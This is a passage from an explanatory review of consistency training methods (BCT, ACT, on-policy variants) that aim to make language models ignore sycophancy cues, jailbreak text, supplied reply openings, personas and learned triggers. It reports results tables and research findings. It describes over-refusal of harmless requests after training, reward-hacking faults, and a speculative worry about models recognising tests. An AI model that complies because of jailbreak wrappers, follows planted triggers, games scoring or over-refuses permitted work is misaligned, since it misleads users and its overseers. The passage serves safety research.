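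with five further inputs that have no effect. The constraint covered the joint effect of x₀ and x₁. It reduced the prediction error with 300, 150 and 50 training examples. With 50 examples, knowing only the form of the curve but enforcing it at evenly spaced points worked better than knowing the exact curve and enforcing it only where there were data. The constraint also reduced the damage when training excluded all examples with x₀ above 0.75 and the test included them. Unlike most of the constraints on readability, this one improved generalisation, because it gave the network true information about the task.

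Averaging over the other inputs can hide how a network works. If f(a, b) = ab and b is equally often 1 and −1, the partial dependence on a is zero everywhere. This suggests that a has no effect, although it determines the magnitude of every output. A network could therefore satisfy a constraint on this average with many different interactions between a and b. Plotting a separate line for each value of b would reveal the interaction, since one line would rise and the other would fall.

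## Training language models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt

To penalise a network for relying on certain inputs, someone must decide which inputs should not matter. In consistency training for language models, the designer likewise chooses a kind of text that should not affect the answer, such as a user's guess, and trains the model to behave the same with and without it.

### Sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance

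A sycophantic model adopts the user's stated view. For example, it may switch from a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one when the user says they prefer it. A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures of invariance, because the model's behaviour changes when only the text around the question or request has changed.

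Let x be the clean prompt, g the operation that adds irrelevant text, and f(x) the probabilities of the model's possible replies. The requirement is f(gx) = f(x). Tied weights can guarantee invariance to rotations, but nobody has a complete list of the remarks a model should ignore, or an architecture that ignores them all. Consistency training therefore applies a soft constraint to a sample of prompts with irrelevant text added. It usually prepares these prompts in advance, whereas adversarial training searches for the worst one at every step.

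### Training on the model's own answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, constrains the output:

1. Give the current model a clean prompt and save its reply.
2. Add the irrelevant text to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the saved reply when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The method does not need correct labels. If the model answers B to the clean question, training pushes it towards B on the wrapped question too, even if the right answer is C.

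Fresh replies also avoid two problems with reusing a fixed set of answers. An older, weaker model may have written the answers, so training on them can make a stronger model worse. The answers may also follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. With BCT, the developer generates the replies with the current model, so they match its current ability and guidelines.

### Matching internal activations

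Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, constrains the residual stream instead:

1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and record the residual stream at every layer, for each token in the ending that the two prompts share.
2. Run the model in training on the wrapped prompt and record the same vectors.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

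over layers and tokens, where h is a vector from the model in training and h₀ the corresponding vector from the original model. Because h₀ is fixed, the model cannot satisfy the constraint by changing how it processes clean prompts.

In these models each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the cue cannot change the activations of the text before it. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching activations at every token position, but training became unstable.

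They also tested the idea without any training, by copying the clean activations into the model while it processed a wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, compared with 49% normally. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the figure to only 65%. The 86% is probably close to the maximum. The model answers 61% of unaltered questions correctly, so if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would avoid any given one about 87% of the time with no suggestion.

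### Effects on sycophancy

The sycophancy tests added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, followed by its accuracy on unaltered questions. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model.

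| Model | Before | ACT | BCT | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

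BCT and ACT did about equally well overall. They raised sycophancy avoidance by 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models but by at most 3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less sycophantic to begin with. BCT closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap to perfect invariance, after allowing for the errors a model would make anyway. Accuracy on unaltered questions mostly held steady or rose slightly, though ACT lowered it by 2.5 points on Gemini and 2.4 on the smallest Gemma.

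Training on the older answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, while training on its own fresh answers lowered it by about one point. This is the clearest evidence for avoiding stale training data.

### Effects on jailbreaks and harmless requests

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples where the model refused the bare request but complied with the wrapped one. They tested attacks on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and used XSTest and WildJailbreak to measure how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The older answers in these experiments came from the previous generation of the same model family.

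| Model | Method | Attacks succeeding, ClearHarm | Attacks succeeding, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
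| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT prevented far more jailbreaks than ACT, but on Gemini it also led to many more refusals of harmless requests. Some of that increase came from how the researchers chose the training settings, and they found other settings that reduced refusals but gave less protection. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would also reduce refusals. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen to look suspicious, so the figures overstate how often the model would wrongly refuse an ordinary user.

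The evidence on stale data is mixed. Training Gemini on older answers preserved more helpfulness than BCT but blocked fewer attacks. The previous-generation model may not have been weak enough for its answers to do much damage, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Constraints on neurons and attention

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods. MLPCT matches neuron activations between the clean and wrapped prompts, using the angle between the two activation vectors. AttCT matches the weights that each attention head gives to the tokens. Averaged over five models, AttCT reduced the effect of a user's suggestion to about 2% of its original size, and MLPCT reduced it to 19%. Both did clearly better than BCT.

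They then tried consistency training on four more failures:

- **Supplied openings.** An attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues in the same spirit.
- **Repeated rejection.** The user rejects every answer for 20 turns, and the model's replies become increasingly distressed.
- **Personas.** The prompt contains biographical facts about a person, and the model begins to answer as that person.
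- **Learned triggers.** Fine-tuning has made a model behave badly only when a particular instruction appears.

The table gives the results for the first three. Lower is better except in the last row, where the right behaviour depends on what the user wants.

| Failure | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compliance after a supplied opening | 52% | 0% | 50% | 46% | not reported |
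| Highly distressed replies at turn 20, open-ended prompts | 62% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Adopting a harmful persona after 32 facts | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Adopting a harmless persona after 32 facts | 97% | 0% | 49% | 52% | 0% |

BCT also reduced misbehaviour from learned triggers to near zero. The internal methods could not work on supplied openings, because the attacker's words come after the prompt. The prompt's activations are therefore identical in both versions, and a loss that compares them is zero before training starts. Repeated rejection is difficult for these methods because the wrapped version contains a long conversation and the clean one only a question, so most of the tokens have no counterpart to match.

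Gautam and colleagues conclude that matching internal activations suits failures caused by a short piece of text added around an unchanged question, while BCT suits failures that develop over a whole reply or conversation. In the rejection experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 78.6% to 77.5% with BCT and to between 74% and 75% with the internal methods.

### On-policy consistency training

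BCT saves its target replies before training starts, so the model never gets feedback on the replies it actually produces along the way. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this with a frozen copy of the original model:

1. The model in training writes a reply to the wrapped prompt.
2. The frozen copy reads the clean prompt and computes the probability it would have given each token of that reply.
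3. Training reduces the average of log p − log q over the reply, where p is the token's probability in the model under training and q its probability in the frozen copy.

Suppose the cue has raised the probability of "B" to 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The log probabilities differ by log 6, or about 1.8, so training makes "B" less likely. When the two probabilities agree, the token contributes nothing.

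The on-policy method reduced the average rate of adopting a user's wrong answer across three models from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Attacks succeeded on 97% of harmful requests when the target had no defence, about 5% with BCT and almost none with the on-policy method. The abstract gives BCT's average defence rate as 87%, which implies that 13% of attacks succeed, but the detailed results support the figure of about 5%. The on-policy method therefore has a modest lead against jailbreaks.

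The on-policy version has a larger lead over BCT in preserving capability. After sycophancy training, BCT lowered the scores of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while the on-policy version kept them within about 7 points of their original values. After jailbreak training, BCT reduced the same model to single-digit accuracy on all three tests, while the on-policy version preserved much of its ability.

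A loss of up to 7 points can fairly be called "minimal" relative to BCT, but it would matter in a deployed model. The three tests also don't cover programming, long documents or conversation. Each training step takes more compute than one in BCT, because the model must generate new replies and the frozen copy must score them.

### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that developers should adopt this approach far more widely. Ordinary training scores each reply separately. A sycophantic reply can look reasonable by itself, and the fault becomes visible only beside the reply to a user with the opposite view. They therefore propose a function φ that scores several prompts and replies together, for example 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

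ordinary objective + λ × average φ.

The same form covers equivariance. For example, a model that learns a statement is true should start to reject statements that contradict it. The form also covers a model's descriptions of itself. Answers that a model gives with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time, and a model that says it would refuse a request should refuse it. Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two replies agree is usually easier than writing the right reply, so a language model can do much of the checking.

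Pres and colleagues argue mainly by showing that many existing methods fit one formula, which does not establish that training for consistency in general would work better than treating each failure separately. They accept that a model could satisfy φ with vague or overcautious replies, so they recommend combining it with training for helpfulness. They also leave open how much consistency would reduce performance on tasks that need sensitivity to context. A more speculative concern is that strong pressure for consistency might give a model a stable picture of itself, which it could use to recognise when people are testing it. They answer that a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee.

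### Consistent but wrong

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) includes an experiment with rate matching, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. Rate matching made Gemma 2 2B much less responsive to wrong suggestions, but after training the model chose D on 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that answered D to every question would be perfectly invariant to suggestions, and correcting for Gemma's preference for D removed much of the method's advantage on that model.

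Consistency training can also spread a fault that a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. Many of these models also confirmed wrong answers, and the researchers measured how often they did so before and after consistency training.

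| Fault | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |

ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT increased it in 13 of 20, which could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to how the models behaved before consistency training. Ordinary models usually behave well on clean prompts, so copying that behaviour helps, but these models' replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic. The other two faults varied more from prompt to prompt, which may be why consistency training weakened them.

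The danger is probably smaller for models that have already had ordinary safety training. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the versions without instruction training and had almost no net effect (−0.2) in the versions with it. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem in their jailbreak experiments by discarding prompts on which the original model behaved badly, but this works only for faults the developer knows how to detect.

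### When the cue is relevant

A user's opinion is irrelevant only if it carries no information about the answer. Suppose a model considers option A 40% likely and option B 60% likely, and the user says A. If the user is right half the time, the model should keep its estimate. If the user is right 90% of the time, the probability of A rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%.

Full invariance would then be a misspecified constraint, because it forces the model to keep the less likely answer.

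Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training preserves this distinction. They trained two small models with BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on the same 1,213 questions, then gave the models questions they could not answer correctly on their own. Suggestions of the right answer lost about as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one, ranging from 2 percentage points less to 7 points more.

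This happens because every method can minimise its objective by ignoring the user. Also, about 80% of the training suggestions were wrong. Changing BCT's targets according to whether the suggestion was right did not fix the problem, because training still reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions together. Gupta and colleagues consider another group's reinforcement-learning method more promising. It rewards correct answers and uses suggestions that are right half the time. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

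The same issue is more serious when a prompt states facts about the user. Suppose someone asks for the usual dose of a painkiller and adds that the patient is six years old. The clean prompt omits the age, so the reply to it probably gives an adult dose. BCT would then train the model to recommend that dose for a child, and ACT would train it to remove the effect of the age from its later activations. If the question were instead about the capital of France, the age should not affect the answer.

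It is even harder to decide whether a user's claimed expertise is relevant. A user who claims to be a doctor should get the same facts about a drug as anyone else, but perhaps in more technical language. If the request is dangerous, the same claim could be a jailbreak, since the model cannot check it. A cue's relevance therefore depends on the question and on which part of the answer it would affect, so no fixed list of irrelevant phrases will work for every prompt.

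Pres and colleagues choose different relations for different prompts. A user's background should not affect the answer when it is irrelevant to the task, while a stated preference may change the answer in a specified way. They add that the preference should come from the user, not from guesses based on protected attributes such as race. A designer can use these relations to specify which information should affect the answer, but someone still has to decide which information that is.

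The on-policy method can also train a model to pay more attention to a detail. In one experiment, Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a safety rule that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training saw only a question about a snack for a 20-month-old, so it had to learn to act on the age without a reminder. For two of three models, this training improved safety warnings on unfamiliar topics more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and for the third the improvement was equal. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, became somewhat too cautious about harmless requests.

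The persona results show how hard it is to decide which parts of a prompt a model should ignore. Training on facts about one notorious dictator stopped Gautam and colleagues' model from adopting any of 44 personas, including Marie Curie and Shakespeare. This protects well against manipulation, but a teacher who wants the model to play Curie for a class would see it as a lost ability.

### Wording and positions not seen in training

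The learned invariance generalises well to new questions that contain a kind of cue seen in training, less well to other kinds of cue, and unreliably to cues in a part of the prompt where none appeared during training.

The effects of training sometimes transfer surprisingly broadly. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT on jailbreaks alone reduced the effect of user suggestions to 42% of its original size in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the opening of a reply was supplied, MLPCT on sycophancy lowered the extra compliance from 52% to 34%. But the same MLPCT training raised the average distress in replies to repeated rejection from 4.5 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale.

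Their evidence on one other transfer is contradictory. They took a model trained to stay calm under rejection and tested it on harmful requests. The main text reports that successful attacks rose from 49% to 87%, while the appendix reports the same rise for refusals. Until someone resolves this, the result cannot count for or against transfer.

Gupta and colleagues tested five unseen kinds of cue, including misleading facts and earlier answers planted in the conversation. Every method reduced the influence of these cues less than that of the trained cue. Rate matching transferred best to the unseen cues, while BCT had virtually no effect on them in Llama 3.1 8B.

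Position mattered even more than wording. All the training cues came before the question, and when the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Cue strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Among cues that the original Llama model followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the influence of those before the answer options and 17% for those after them. Gautam and colleagues saw an even larger effect of position in the model they had trained to stay calm. Its score on moral questions rose from 53 to 63 out of 100 when facts about a harmful persona came before the question, and fell from 78 to 48 when the same facts came after it.

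Measurements inside the models suggest why the invariance is patchy. A few attention heads carry a cue's influence to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, they corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Consistency training had weakened the trained cue's effect through this pathway but left the pathway in place, so other cues could still influence the answer through it.

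When Gupta and colleagues placed the training cues at four different points in the prompt, BCT also worked on cues at the end. However, varying the placement halved BCT's effect on Llama for cues at the beginning, and neither model learned to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.
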